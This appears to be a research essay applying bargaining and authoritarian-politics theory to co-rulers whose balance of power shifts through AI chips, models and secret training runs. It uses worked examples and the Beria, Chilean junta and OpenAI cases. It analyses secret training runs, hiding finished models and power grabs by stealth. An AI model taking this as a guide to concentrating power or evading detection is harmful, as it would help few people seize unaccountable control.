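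On Singh's account, the balance of power can shift before a training run finishes. If the commanders think that one ruler will be unbeatable in six months, some of them may start doing that ruler favours now. The declining ruler then has less time to act than the technical schedule implies. A rising ruler who encourages this belief gains followers, but also gives the declining ruler more reason to attack at once.

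Expectations would matter less if machines did all the guarding, because a drone has no career to protect and obeys whoever it has been trained and authorized to obey. But if systems told to obey the council relied on official announcements to determine who speaks for it during a split, rivals would still fight to control those announcements, as coup plotters have fought to control broadcasting stations.

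### Attacking an advantage that may not exist

Mueller argues that AI can cause a war only if leaders want to use force and deterrence then fails. Both depend on what leaders believe AI will do, and he thinks these beliefs matter more than how fast the technology actually advances. Even if Fearon is right that AGI would never permit a disarming strike, a government might attack because it feared one. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what its AI could do to a nervous rival, though he recognises that AI companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate.

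Such a mistake can lead a ruler to attack when a credible offer would have been better than fighting. In the earlier example of two evenly matched rulers, the declining ruler attacked because a colleague's chance of winning was about to rise to 0.8, which left the best credible offer just below the 8 that fighting was worth. Suppose the declining ruler was wrong, and the new model would have raised that chance only to 0.55. The colleague could then have credibly offered up to 11.64.

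The colleague could say that the model is disappointing, but a ruler planning a purge would say the same. This is the problem of private information, Fearon's other explanation for war. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps considers a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities more dangerous than AGI itself, and suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Openness would help in this example only because the fear is mistaken.

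People can also underestimate the threat from a rival's lead in AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's kind of model will lead to superintelligence. A co-ruler with such doubts might ignore a real threat until it was too late to respond. That would keep the peace but leave the rising ruler in control.

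Mueller is fairly optimistic about states, because wars between them are rare and leaders usually avoid risks they recognise as large. He is more worried about small attacks whose perpetrator can stay hidden, such as sabotage, hacking or assassination, because a threat to retaliate deters little if nobody knows whom to punish. Co-rulers have many chances to attack each other this way. A power failure or a corrupted file could pass for an accident, and the only person able to prove otherwise might be the ruler who keeps the logs, who might also have caused it.

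*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most direct study of whether a race for AGI could lead to preventive war. Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war between states is low in absolute terms. According to Clark, they expect the danger to be greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever builds AGI first.

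Their framework has four variables. The comparison with co-rulers in the table is an inference and does not come from their paper.

| Variable | Between rival states | Among co-rulers |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Nuclear weapons limit what a lead can achieve | Could be decisive if AI already commands the guards |
| Whether an attack would work | Hundreds of targets in another country | A few people and sites, some of which the attacker can enter |
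| What an attack would cost | Possibly a nuclear war | Perhaps one violent night, though a failed attacker may not survive it |
| Whether later conflict or harsh demands seem inevitable | The weaker state keeps its own territory and army | The weaker ruler may have nowhere to retreat to |

Co-rulers look more exposed than states on the first two variables. The cost is harder to judge. A purge might do little damage to the country, but the person ordering it risks death, and the formula for patient rulers does not count that risk separately. A ruler who mainly wants to stay alive might accept a much smaller share rather than take a 50% chance of losing. But the same ruler would attack more readily if the weaker partner seemed likely to be executed anyway. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for states therefore can't simply be applied to a ruling group.

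*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, like an earlier version of the paper, finds that a preventive attack is more likely when a state wants to keep its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to stop a rival from getting one. Among co-rulers, the person with the only frontier model might thus be the one to strike after learning that a colleague had stolen the weights and was looking for chips to run them, because the monopolist's relative power would then be declining.

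## Could the rulers bargain over the AI assets themselves?

A ruler who is about to pull ahead could give away some of the advantage. In the calculations so far, the rising ruler could offer a colleague revenue, offices and other benefits, but these did not stop the shift in power. Rulers can also trade chips, model weights and access rights. If the rising ruler hands over enough of these, the colleague has less to fear after the shift, and the two may have no reason to fight.

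### Giving up power in small steps

Territory raises the same problem, because it is both a prize and a source of military strength. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models two states that share a territory. In each period, one state announces a new division, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. A state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. Fearon suggests that groups inside an authoritarian regime may face a similar problem, since any power they concede could help their opponents take more.

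Fearon proves that neither state fights in equilibrium, meaning when each responds as well as it can to the other, even though every concession makes the next demand harder to resist. The proof assumes that neither state enjoys gambling for its own sake, that the territory can be divided into pieces of any size, and that a state's chance of winning changes smoothly with the share of it a state holds.

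A small concession reduces the weaker side's future strength, but it also gives that side another period of peaceful use of whatever it keeps. Some demand is always small enough for these two effects to cancel out and make conceding as good as fighting for the weaker side. The other side does best to demand exactly that much, because demanding more would start a wasteful war. Strategists call this salami tactics, because one side takes thin slices that are each too small to be worth fighting over.

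Suppose two co-rulers each hold half the state's chips, and each one's chance of winning a fight equals their share. One demands chips from the other, who would lose a tenth of all future benefits in a fight, whoever wins. If the discount factor is 0.95, then by Fearon's formula the ruler making the demands can take 0.5% of the state's chips in each period, and will have all of them after 100 periods. If chips made no difference to a fight, that ruler could take an extra 10% at once but would then have to stop. Rulers therefore do give up a source of power, but more slowly than an ordinary benefit.

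The long-run outcome depends on how strongly the chips affect the chance of winning. The table starts from the same even split, and the same ruler sets the terms.

| Effect of an extra 1% of the chips on the chance of winning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Half a percentage point | The split moves towards 70–30 and stays there |
| One point | The other ruler has no chips after 100 periods |
| Two points | The other ruler has no chance of winning after about 50 periods |

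In the last case, a ruler who starts with less than 40% of the chips would have to make one concession after another until almost nothing was left, even with the ability to name the terms.

AI could fit any of these rows. If extra chips mostly run experiments that repeat one another, each one adds less strength than the last, and the rulers may settle into a rough balance. But if extra chips produce better models, which then speed up research, a small lead in chips could give a ruler a disproportionately large advantage.

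Peace in this model can therefore mean that one ruler takes over without a fight. Fearon finds that a state close to extinction may surrender without fighting, because a war it would almost certainly lose would only do it more harm. A co-ruler who expected to be executed after surrendering the last data centre would have less reason to give up peacefully, and might resist while still holding enough chips to affect the outcome.

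### When a small concession crosses a threshold

Some concessions change the balance of power abruptly. Fearon imagines a river between two capitals, where an army that gains a foothold on the far bank can quickly conquer the rest. The Golan Heights are a real example of a small territory with great military value. A state can't give up such a place in small pieces, because one piece carries most of the advantage.

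A threshold like this causes a war only if one side is dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than live with the present division forever. That side would like to promise to make no further demands after crossing the river, but neither side would believe the promise. In Fearon's model, even a small jump in the chance of winning can then cause a war if the states care enough about the future.

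Powell replies that this result depends on how Fearon models the losses from war. In Fearon's model, war causes a fixed, one-time loss, which is negligible compared with everything that very patient states expect to gain later. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all later benefits, the loss remains large however patient the states are. With that change, and if the side that has to concede makes the offers, Powell finds that only a jump larger than d/(1 − d) causes a war. When d is 0.2, the threshold is 0.25, the same as for a power shift that nobody chose.

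Suppose two patient rulers, Clara and Daniel, would destroy a fifth of the benefits by fighting. Clara has 75% of the benefits and a 60% chance of winning. Daniel has 25% but could expect 32% from a fight (0.4 × 0.8), so he is dissatisfied. The smallest useful block of chips that Clara can give him would let him train a frontier model and raise his chance of winning to 70%. He could then expect 56% from a fight (0.7 × 0.8), which would leave at most 44% for Clara. She can expect 48% by fighting now (0.6 × 0.8), so she fights rather than give him the chips.

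If the chips raised Daniel's chance to only 60%, he could secure 48%, and Clara could keep up to 52%. She would then rather hand over the chips than fight.

This assumes that Clara sets the terms and keeps whatever the two save by not fighting. If Daniel sets them, he will leave her only what she could secure from her weaker position, which is 32% after a rise to 60%, so she would fight. Powell shows that when the dissatisfied side has all the bargaining power, a jump of any size can cause a war between very patient players. A ruler who must give up a decisive asset therefore needs some assurance about who will set the terms afterwards.

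The rulers could avoid this problem by dealing with Daniel's dissatisfaction first. If he already received a third of the benefits, he would have no reason to fight for more, and Clara would not need to give him the chips. In Fearon's model, thresholds are harmless when power is either roughly equal or so unequal that the weaker side has nothing to gain from a fight.

Chips come close to the smooth case, since one ruler can hand them to another a thousand at a time. But a ruler may need a minimum number to train a frontier model quickly enough for it to be useful, so one more shipment could matter much more than earlier ones.

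A finished model can't be handed over piece by piece, and its abilities can appear suddenly. A ruler who received a model like those that defeated the AI Security Institute's hardened network might go from having no chance of breaking into a colleague's network to having a very good chance. The giver would have no intermediate version to offer first unless they had deliberately trained one.

An administrator can grant a colleague access rights to 1,000 hours of use this month and 2,000 the next, but can also withdraw them. The colleague would therefore depend on the administrator's goodwill, which a declining ruler can't rely on. Chips in a building held by the colleague's own guards are a better concession because the administrator would have to fight to get them back.

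### Selling part of a lead

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, argues that a large and rapid power shift cannot explain a war by itself. In his model, two states bargain over territory and also over the weapons and other resources that determine who would win a war. The rising state can give up some of these resources now to limit what it will be able to demand later, so war never occurs in equilibrium, no matter how large or fast the expected shift is.

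The rising ruler may not have to give up much. In the earlier example of a jump from 0.5 to 0.8, the best credible offer was 7.84, just short of the 8 that fighting was worth. If the rising ruler gave away enough chips to limit the jump to 0.78, the best credible offer would rise to about 8.14, above the value of fighting.

If the rising ruler will set the terms afterwards, the rise has to stop at about 0.54. This is a much larger sacrifice, but it may still be worth making, because the rising ruler could expect about 12 of the 20 available under such a deal, compared with 8 from fighting now.

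States have made similar bargains. After the First World War, the United States was building a fleet that would soon overtake Britain's. According to Chadefaux, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of five powers and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, France, West Germany and other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. West Germany could keep growing, but France would have early warning if West Germany tried to turn that growth into weapons.

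Chadefaux suspects that many more cases have gone unrecorded, because states that expect a hostile reaction often choose not to build the weapons. This is plausible but hard to test, since a state may also hold back because it lacks the money or doesn't want the weapons.

Transferring or destroying chips is more convincing than promising to slow down, because a ruler who pauses a training run can restart it almost at once, and one who deletes a model can't prove that no copy survives. A navy that scraps a battleship, by contrast, needs years to replace it. A slower schedule can also make a deal possible, as it did when the rise to 0.8 took three periods, but only if the colleague trusts the rising ruler to keep to it.

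A ruler can't hand over every advantage. According to Chadefaux, states can't easily transfer knowledge, training or morale, but they can usually compensate by giving up more of their material strength. For example, suppose a ruler's strength is the number of chips they hold multiplied by the quality of their software. A ruler whose software is four times as good as a colleague's could restore the balance by keeping 20% of the chips and letting the colleague have 80%.

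Such a trade could also help with thresholds. If receiving a new model would raise Daniel's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and returning some chips would lower it by 20, he and Clara could make both transfers at the same moment, so that his chance rises by only 10 points. But these effects are hard to estimate in advance.

If the rising ruler gives too little, the colleague still has reason to attack. But giving too much reverses the commitment problem, Chadefaux notes, and the giver then has to fear what the recipient will do next. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller makes the related point that a state that shares AI technology with a rival may make the rival less hostile but also makes it better able to attack.

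### Patience and third parties

Chips provide benefits as well as power. A ruler who gives some away loses AI labour that runs hospitals and designs products, along with the AI that pilots drones and plans military operations. Chadefaux considers such assets harder to bargain over than weapons. China, for example, might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours.

Fearon assumed that both sides were equally patient. Chadefaux shows that without this assumption, war can occur even when power changes smoothly, if the asset affects the odds of winning strongly enough. The danger is greatest when the rising side is impatient and the declining side is patient. The declining side wants a large share now to protect its future position, but the rising side cares too little about the future to give up that much today. For example, the rising side could be an elderly ruler in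 charge of AI training, and the declining side a younger colleague whose human guards are about to lose their jobs to machines.

A ruling group usually has more than two members, and a ruler who gives chips to one member to reassure them becomes weaker against the others. Suppose three rulers hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the chips. If the first gives 15% of the total to the third, the shares become 35%, 30% and 35%. The first ruler's lead over the second shrinks from 20 points to 5. The second, who took no part in the trade, falls from second place to last and may demand compensation too. If the first ruler had destroyed those chips instead, the shares would have been about 41%, 35% and 24% of a smaller total, and the ranking would have stayed the same.

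Chadefaux models a state that bargains with two neighbours and finds that the state may prefer war with one to making concessions that would weaken it against the other. The model is very simple, with no alliances and no dealings between the two neighbours, so it shows only that the problem can arise.

A rising state might agree to reduce its strength in stages, but a new leader could abandon the schedule. Co-rulers face the same risk if they plan to transfer chips over several years, because a successor would inherit the chips not yet transferred but might not feel bound by the promise to hand them over.

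### Training in secret

A ruler can't bargain over a training run they don't know about. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) studies power shifts that come from a decision to arm rather than from economic growth. In the model, one state decides whether to invest in weapons that will make it much stronger later, and the other decides whether to attack before then. If the second state can see the investment and would rather fight than let the shift happen, the threat of attack deters the first state from investing, and there is no war.

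If the investment may go unnoticed, the first state could be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its strength only when the other state can no longer stop it. The other state knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the first is arming.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two patient rulers are evenly matched, and a fight would destroy 20% of the benefits. One of them, the trainer, could secretly do a training run that uses up 6% of the benefits and raises the trainer's chance of winning to 80%. If the run succeeds, the rulers divide the benefits according to their new strength and split equally what they save by not fighting. Each cell shows the trainer's share first and the colleague's second.

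| | Colleague waits | Colleague attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No secret run | 50 and 50 | 40 and 40 |
| Secret run | 68 and 26 | 34 and 40 |

If the colleague can see the run, they will attack, because they get 40 by attacking and 26 otherwise. The trainer would then get 34 instead of 50, so the trainer doesn't start the run.

Now suppose the colleague can see nothing. If the colleague always waited, the trainer would start a secret run, and if the trainer always started one, the colleague would attack. But if the colleague always attacked, the run would waste money, and without a run the colleague would have no reason to attack. In equilibrium, both randomize. The trainer starts a secret run about 42% of the time, and the colleague attacks 75% of the time. About 58% of the attacks hit a trainer who had no secret run.

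Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming. The same happens in this example if a fight destroys only 10% of the benefits. The chance of a secret run falls to about 19% because the threat of attack is more credible. But the colleague still attacks about 78% of the time, and now about 81% of those attacks are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003 over suspected weapons programmes that investigators never found.

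A real colleague might notice unusual power use, new chip deliveries or engineers who stop answering messages, so these percentages are not forecasts. In the first version of the example, suppose an inspection caught at least 53% of secret runs and never raised a false alarm, and the colleague attacked only after finding a run. The trainer would then do better not to start one, and both rulers would keep 50.

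Long runs are easier to deter because the colleague has more chances to find them. If inspectors have a 10% chance each week of discovering a secret run, they will catch about 57% of eight-week runs but only 19% of two-week runs. Better training methods or more chips could therefore make a secret run attractive by shortening it.

A finished model may be even harder to notice. Its owner can use it before anyone else sees it, and the colleague's only clue may be that the owner's research is suddenly going well. Companies already keep new models to themselves for a time, as Anthropic did in 2026.

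A ruler who hides a model cannot use it to win concessions, because the other rulers do not know they have anything to fear. But revealing the model before it controls the guards or drones could provoke an attack while its owner is still vulnerable. The owner therefore has the most reason for secrecy between the end of training and deployment, when the other rulers have their last chance to act.

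### Why inspections can make an attack easier

A ruler with no secret training run would want to prove it, most obviously by letting the others inspect its data centres. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) explain why states often refuse arms inspections. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promises, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. They argue that this problem undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War.

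Battleships were comparatively easy to monitor because foreign observers could count them without learning how to sink them. An inspector looking for a secret training run may have to enter a data centre and examine its records, and could also learn where the guards stand, how to cut the power and who holds the administrator's credentials. A dishonest inspector might copy the model weights.

Suppose two evenly matched, patient rulers each have half of the benefits, and a fight would destroy a fifth of the total. Attacking is worth 40% of the total to either ruler, so both prefer peace. If one inspects the other's data centre and learns enough to raise their chance of winning from 50% to 65%, attacking becomes worth 52% to them. The inspected ruler could keep the peace by giving up slightly more than 2% of the total, but may prefer to refuse the inspection. The other ruler could then take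 the refusal as evidence of a secret training run.

Mutual inspections can make matters worse, even though they might seem fairer. If both rulers learn enough from them to gain 15 percentage points by striking first, each needs at least 52% of the benefits to prefer peace, and no division can give them both that much. Inspections meant to prevent a preventive attack would then create a first-strike advantage, unless each ruler could move guards and change credentials quickly enough to make the other's knowledge useless.

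In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is an especially hard case for arms control, a "dead zone". Civilian and military AI are often almost identical, so a state can disguise one as the other. Both sectors also depend on AI, so inspectors would have to examine much of the economy as well as the armed forces. They could discover valuable algorithms and training data, and might learn how the armed forces use AI and where those forces are vulnerable. Nuclear programmes are easier to monitor because they have distinctive facilities and occupy a much narrower part of the economy.

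Both problems could be severe among co-rulers, because a state that runs on AI would use it in every ministry. A ruler who let colleagues inspect all of it would show them how the ruler's own part of the government worked. Inspection would be easier than between states in one way, because inspectors could work permanently at a few sites in the same country instead of waiting for permission to cross a border.

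Vaynman and Volpe nonetheless propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as better prices from governments and access to profitable markets.

Co-rulers would have no such market to reward them, but they could borrow the idea of making dangerous activity easier to recognise. They might reserve one data centre for training and use the others only to run finished models. Any large training run elsewhere would then break the rules, whatever its purpose, and inspectors could look for it without studying the models. A ruler who controlled the training site alone would still be a danger to the others, so the co-rulers would have to run it jointly.

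## What happened when one member of a ruling group gained power quickly?

Several ruling groups have had a member who ran the secret police or commanded the largest army, though none has yet had to inspect a member's data centre. In 1953, the Soviet leadership arrested Lavrentiy Beria, the colleague it feared, within four months of Stalin's death. The Chilean junta that took power in 1973 lasted sixteen and a half years, though it expelled one of its members during that time.

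### Beria and the secret police

When Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953, his lieutenants divided the top government posts among themselves. Georgii Malenkov became premier, Viacheslav Molotov foreign minister and Nikolai Bulganin defence minister, while Lavrentii Beria took control of the police. Semukhina and Reynolds's *Soviet Police Developments 1953–1985* reports that the interior and state security ministries merged under Beria ten days after Stalin's death, and that he began replacing key staff to ensure loyalty. The CIA study *The Beria Purge* adds that he carried out a purge in the republic of Georgia and restored his own followers to office there.

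Beria's ministry had troops, but its control of information may have mattered more. *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, the historian Joseph Torigian's study of Soviet and Chinese power struggles, describes how Beria used the ministry to report on officials in Lithuania, Ukraine and Belorussia without going through the party. He also had access to archives that could incriminate the other leaders, all of whom had served under Stalin. He ran the nuclear programme so secretively that Malenkov, the head of the government, knew nothing about the work on a hydrogen bomb.

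The others could see very little of what Beria was doing. Malenkov and Nikita Khrushchev, who worked in the party's central office, would not talk in Malenkov's home because they feared hidden microphones. Years later, they acknowledged that nobody had been listening. Bulganin claimed after the arrest that Beria had kept recordings of five leaders, but Beria denied ordering any eavesdropping. According to one account, he had ignored an offer of damaging material about Malenkov. Torigian concludes that nobody may ever know whether Beria planned to use such material, and that the possibility was reason enough for his colleagues to move against him.

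Beria tried hard to be liked. He freed Molotov's wife from prison the day after Stalin's funeral, cleared the name of another leader's dead brother and suggested that the state build country houses for the elite. If Khrushchev didn't telephone for a day, Beria rang to ask why. He also banned torture and proposed letting citizens live where they chose. This made his colleagues more anxious, because they thought he was building his own popularity at the party's expense. None of this reduced his control of the police, and he could have taken back most of the favours.

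Beria's colleagues considered a milder solution. Anastas Mikoyan, the trade minister, later said he had agreed only to put Beria in charge of the oil industry, and the draft of Malenkov's speech for the decisive meeting proposed the same thing. Beria would probably have preferred that job to execution, but his colleagues couldn't safely offer it while he commanded the guards. As Khrushchev wrote, Beria could have had them arrested as soon as they raised the subject.

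On 26 June, sixteen weeks after Stalin's death, army officers hid near a meeting of the Presidium, the party's inner leadership, and came in on a signal to arrest Beria. Some of the leaders jumped from their seats, apparently because nobody had told them the plan. The army held Beria in an underground bunker where he couldn't reach his forces. The plotters had sent the commander of the Moscow military region, who supported Beria, to a military exercise, and the army moved two tank divisions into the city. A special court condemned Beria, and he was dead by the end of the year.

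The timing fits the idea that the other leaders acted while they still could. The army was the only force that could defeat the police, and Beria seemed to be trying to gain control of it. Khrushchev told Mikoyan that Beria had threatened to remove Bulganin as defence minister, which helped win Mikoyan over. If a loyal follower of Beria had taken over the defence ministry, the others would have had nobody to send in to arrest him.

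Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup. Molotov later called the story foolishness but still defended the arrest, saying, "He was dangerous. And we could not take a risk." The leaders therefore arrested Beria on suspicion, as the theory of hidden build-ups predicts. They also lost very little by doing so, and Powell's condition implies that even a modest power shift can cause a fight when the two sides would lose little by fighting.

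Beria's rivals had other motives besides fear of a power shift. The older revolutionaries resented his lack of respect for their seniority, and several leaders believed he had used compromising material against them under Stalin. Khrushchev may have wanted to silence a witness to his own part in mass repression in Ukraine. Most of the testimony comes from the winners, who needed to show that Beria had been dangerous. Policy disagreements seem to have mattered much less than people once thought, so the struggle for power is a better explanation, though not necessarily a complete one.

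Beria's police did not fight for him. Time's *RUSSIA* reported that after his fall, the party newspaper Pravda accused him of choosing staff for their personal loyalty. Yet his former deputy, Sergei Kruglov, took over the ministry. The CIA saw this as a sign of how little loyalty senior Soviet officials had. AI systems trained to obey one ruler might not change sides so easily. They might also keep following that ruler's standing instructions after an arrest, so detaining the ruler would not be enough to stop the systems.

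The victory left open who would rule. Khrushchev had looked like the weakest of the main contenders in March 1953, but he became the dominant leader. The survivors cut the police ministry's staff and put state security under closer party control. In 1964 the security service, by then called the KGB, was decisive in removing Khrushchev.

### The Chilean junta

The commanders of Chile's army, navy and air force and the head of its national police seized power together on 11 September 1973. General Augusto Pinochet of the army chaired the junta. In June 1974 a decree gave him executive power but required the four men to make the junta's decisions unanimously. He took the title of president that December. The other three had accepted a more powerful colleague, but each kept a veto over new laws.

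They also made themselves hard to remove. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* (1985), a 1976 decree exempted the members from the armed forces' ordinary retirement rules. After that, a member could leave only by dying, resigning or becoming permanently unable to serve.

Pinochet relied mainly on the army and the presidency. In the usual account, he used army promotions and retirements to remove possible rivals, and reduced the junta to approving what he wanted. The commission concluded that all power had become concentrated in the junta and, within it, in the president.

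Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, disagrees with the common view that Pinochet achieved supremacy. He started with that view but gradually changed his mind as he read the regime's own documents. These include transcripts of the junta's secret meetings, though he thinks he would probably have made the same argument without them. He argues that the unanimity rule and a partial separation of executive and legislative powers stopped any one member from dominating the legal system. When Pinochet tried to take both powers for himself, the navy and air force commanders successfully resisted, and the constitution of 1980 was the compromise that ended the conflict. Barros also rejected the common view in an earlier article, *Personalization and Institutional Constraints* (2001).

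The transcripts are much better evidence of the junta's decisions than the public decrees that earlier accounts had to rely on. They are weaker evidence of what happened outside the meetings. A commander who expected trouble might never have raised an objection in a meeting, where the minutes could record it.

The removal of Gustavo Leigh, the air force commander, is the hardest case for Barros's view. Leigh had opposed Pinochet's amassing of power, and in July 1978 he publicly called for a timetable for returning to civilian rule. The other three junta members wanted him to resign, but he refused. On 24 July they declared him permanently unable to serve, although he was in good health. Most of the air force's generals left with him, and General Fernando Matthei took his place.

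The unanimity rule let Leigh veto laws, but it didn't stop the other three from removing him once they agreed to stretch the meaning of "unable". Pinochet still needed the navy and police commanders to agree. If either had refused, he would have had to tolerate Leigh or use force against another armed service.

Pinochet gained power slowly enough that the other commanders could see each decree and promotion as it came. Leigh was removed almost five years after the coup. As his power declined, Leigh chose to argue instead of attack. He lost his position, but nobody killed him, and the air force didn't fight for him.

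The junta also remained a constraint on Pinochet after Leigh had gone. In October 1988 Chileans voted against giving Pinochet another eight years in office. Pinochet had helped to put Matthei on the junta, but the air force was still separate from the army, and Matthei acknowledged the result to reporters that night before the government did. Barros argues that the constitution had prevented the dictatorship from deciding the outcome by itself.

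This independence came from how Chile's forces were organised. The army's promotions office did not control who commanded a warship. Four co-rulers whose drones all ran the same model could have the same unanimity rule but much less protection, because whoever changed the model would change all four forces.

### How a leader gains power by stealth

Beria's colleagues acted before they knew what he intended, while Leigh waited until he could no longer win. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the political scientist Milan Svolik models the choice both faced. In his model, a leader shares power with a group of allies and can use the position to take more power at their expense. The allies try to deter this by threatening a coup.

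Much of what a leader does is hidden, so allies see only ambiguous signs of a power grab, such as a new appointment or a missing budget line. They have no mild way to punish the leader, so they must either do nothing or rebel and risk death. If they do nothing and the leader has gained power, a later rebellion is less likely to succeed.

In an invented example, a rebellion by the leader's allies would at first have a 60% chance of success, and each successful power grab by the leader lowers that chance by 10 percentage points. The allies would rebel only if the chance were above 35%. After two grabs it is 40%, so the leader still has reason to fear a rebellion. After the third it is 30%, and the allies would not rebel. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can credibly threaten the leader and "established" once they no longer can.

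The signs may also mislead the allies. Suppose the leader makes a grab in one year out of ten, and the allies notice something suspicious in 80% of those years and in 20% of the others. When they notice something, the chance that a grab has taken place is only about 31%. They would usually be wrong if they rebelled at every warning, but the leader could make the third grab while they waited for proof.

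Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that sharing power within the ruling group is one of the two basic problems of dictatorship, alongside controlling the population. His data on authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2008 support this. About two thirds of those leaders lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders from their own regimes overthrew more than two thirds of that group. So insiders removed almost half of all the leaders, far more than popular uprisings did.

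Leaders stayed in office for anywhere from a few days to nearly 50 years, with a median of about three and a half years. Under the model, we would expect this pattern if most leaders fell while their power was still contested and a few became too powerful for their allies to threaten.

The data do not show why the insiders rebelled. Some feared a leader who was growing stronger, but others wanted the job or disliked a policy. The figures also count only leaders who lost office, not colleagues whom a leader removed, so they include cases like Khrushchev's but not Leigh's.

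In Svolik's model, the allies usually get a chance to respond after each grab. A new AI model that took over the guards could have the effect of all three grabs at once. The allies' chance of success would then fall from good to poor, with no stage in between at which they could rebel.

### When councils and parties help

Dictators often set up bodies that limit their own freedom. In *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, Boix and Svolik (2013) argue that they do this because secrecy makes it hard for allies to know whether the leader is keeping to the agreement to share power. A party, legislature or advisory council gives those allies regular information. This can protect the leader too, because better-informed allies are less likely to rebel over a mistaken suspicion.

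In the example above, suppose the leader has to explain budgets and appointments to a council each month, so that harmless events look suspicious in only 5% of years instead of 20%. A warning is then correct about 64% of the time. The allies can take warnings more seriously, and an honest leader has less to fear from false alarms.

However, a council does not replace the threat of rebellion. Boix and Svolik argue that such institutions fail or break down when an imbalance of power within the ruling group makes that threat no longer credible. The members might still meet regularly and learn how much power they had lost, but they could not use the threat of rebellion to restrain the stronger member. An earlier version of the paper, *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik 2009), attributes the credibility of the threat to the allies' political opportunities rather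 than to a shared belief about when to act. On that view, a clear rule about what counts as a violation would do little for co-rulers who could not enforce it.

Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers and reduces the leader's discretion over resources. In Chile, the commanders had their own armed services as well as votes. By Meng's argument, a seat on an AI oversight board would not constrain a leader if it came with no chips, credentials or staff.

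Sharing power with a colleague is risky because anyone strong enough to enforce a promise is also strong enough to attack. In a model by the political scientist Paine, sharing power does not always solve the commitment problem, because it can increase the threat to the ruler who shares it. The Soviet leaders gave Beria a real share of the state in March 1953, and in June they feared his share the most.

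The Presidium also had rules, which the plotters broke. The party constitution let the larger Central Committee decide who belonged to the leadership, and entitled a member to be present when others judged his conduct. The Committee learned of Beria's arrest only afterwards, and he never got to address its members. Following the rules would have meant warning him. When colleagues believe that one of them could use a delay to arrest the rest, they may first abandon the procedures that take a few weeks.

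### The founders of OpenAI

The nearest case involving AI took place at OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015. In 2017, these four discussed creating a for-profit company that could raise the money they needed for compute, but they could not agree on who would control it.

Emails between OpenAI's founders became public through the company's statements and a lawsuit that Musk brought in 2024. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. He wrote that this control would quickly diminish as the board grew, but by then he would have had more power than anyone else to refuse to give it up.

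Sutskever and Brockman did not accept the proposed structure. In a September 2017 email, they told Musk that it could leave him with absolute control over AGI, whatever he intended at the time. They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory might establish. They thought it made no sense to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also had doubts about Altman and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

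This is very close to Ben's reasoning about Ana's lease. Sutskever and Brockman objected to depending on Musk's goodwill once he gained control, and they said so while they could still refuse. They did not need to believe he was lying to make this objection. Brockman's private notes from that autumn, which became public in the lawsuit, describe the moment as a chance to get free of Musk.

Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI created a for-profit arm the following year. In 2023 he founded a rival, xAI, which now trains frontier models in its own data centres. The founders avoided giving one person control of OpenAI, but their split eventually added another competitor to the race they had worried about.

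The 2017 dispute among OpenAI's founders was peaceful partly because it came early, before OpenAI had a model that gave anyone power over the others. No founder had to act immediately to avoid permanent submission. Each could also leave with their money and skills. But a co-ruler who leaves the council may have no safe place to go, and the others might not let them leave knowing how the AI works.

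A company is only a partial analogy for a group that holds supreme power, because a company operates under law. The founders could write contracts and expect a court to enforce them. Musk tried to use this protection when he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit mission he had paid for. When the case came to trial in 2026, the jury found that he had sued too late, and it did not decide whether anyone had broken a promise.

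The record is also incomplete, despite its size. OpenAI published emails that helped its defence, and Musk's lawyers filed those that supported his claims. The founders' fears are well documented because they wrote them down at the time, but emails can't show whether Musk would have given up control as he said he would.

### A board that could not enforce its decision

OpenAI's next struggle over control tested the formal authority of its nonprofit board. On 17 November 2023 the board used its legal right to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever was among the directors who voted for the dismissal.

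Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them and which supplied the compute OpenAI depended on. If they left, the board could keep the company's name and legal control of it, but the company would have almost no staff. Sutskever himself signed the employees' letter. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

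Altman won because the people who did the work would follow him and had somewhere else to go, not because he controlled a secret training run or the model weights. Similar human resistance could protect a council of co-rulers against one of its members, or a member against the council.

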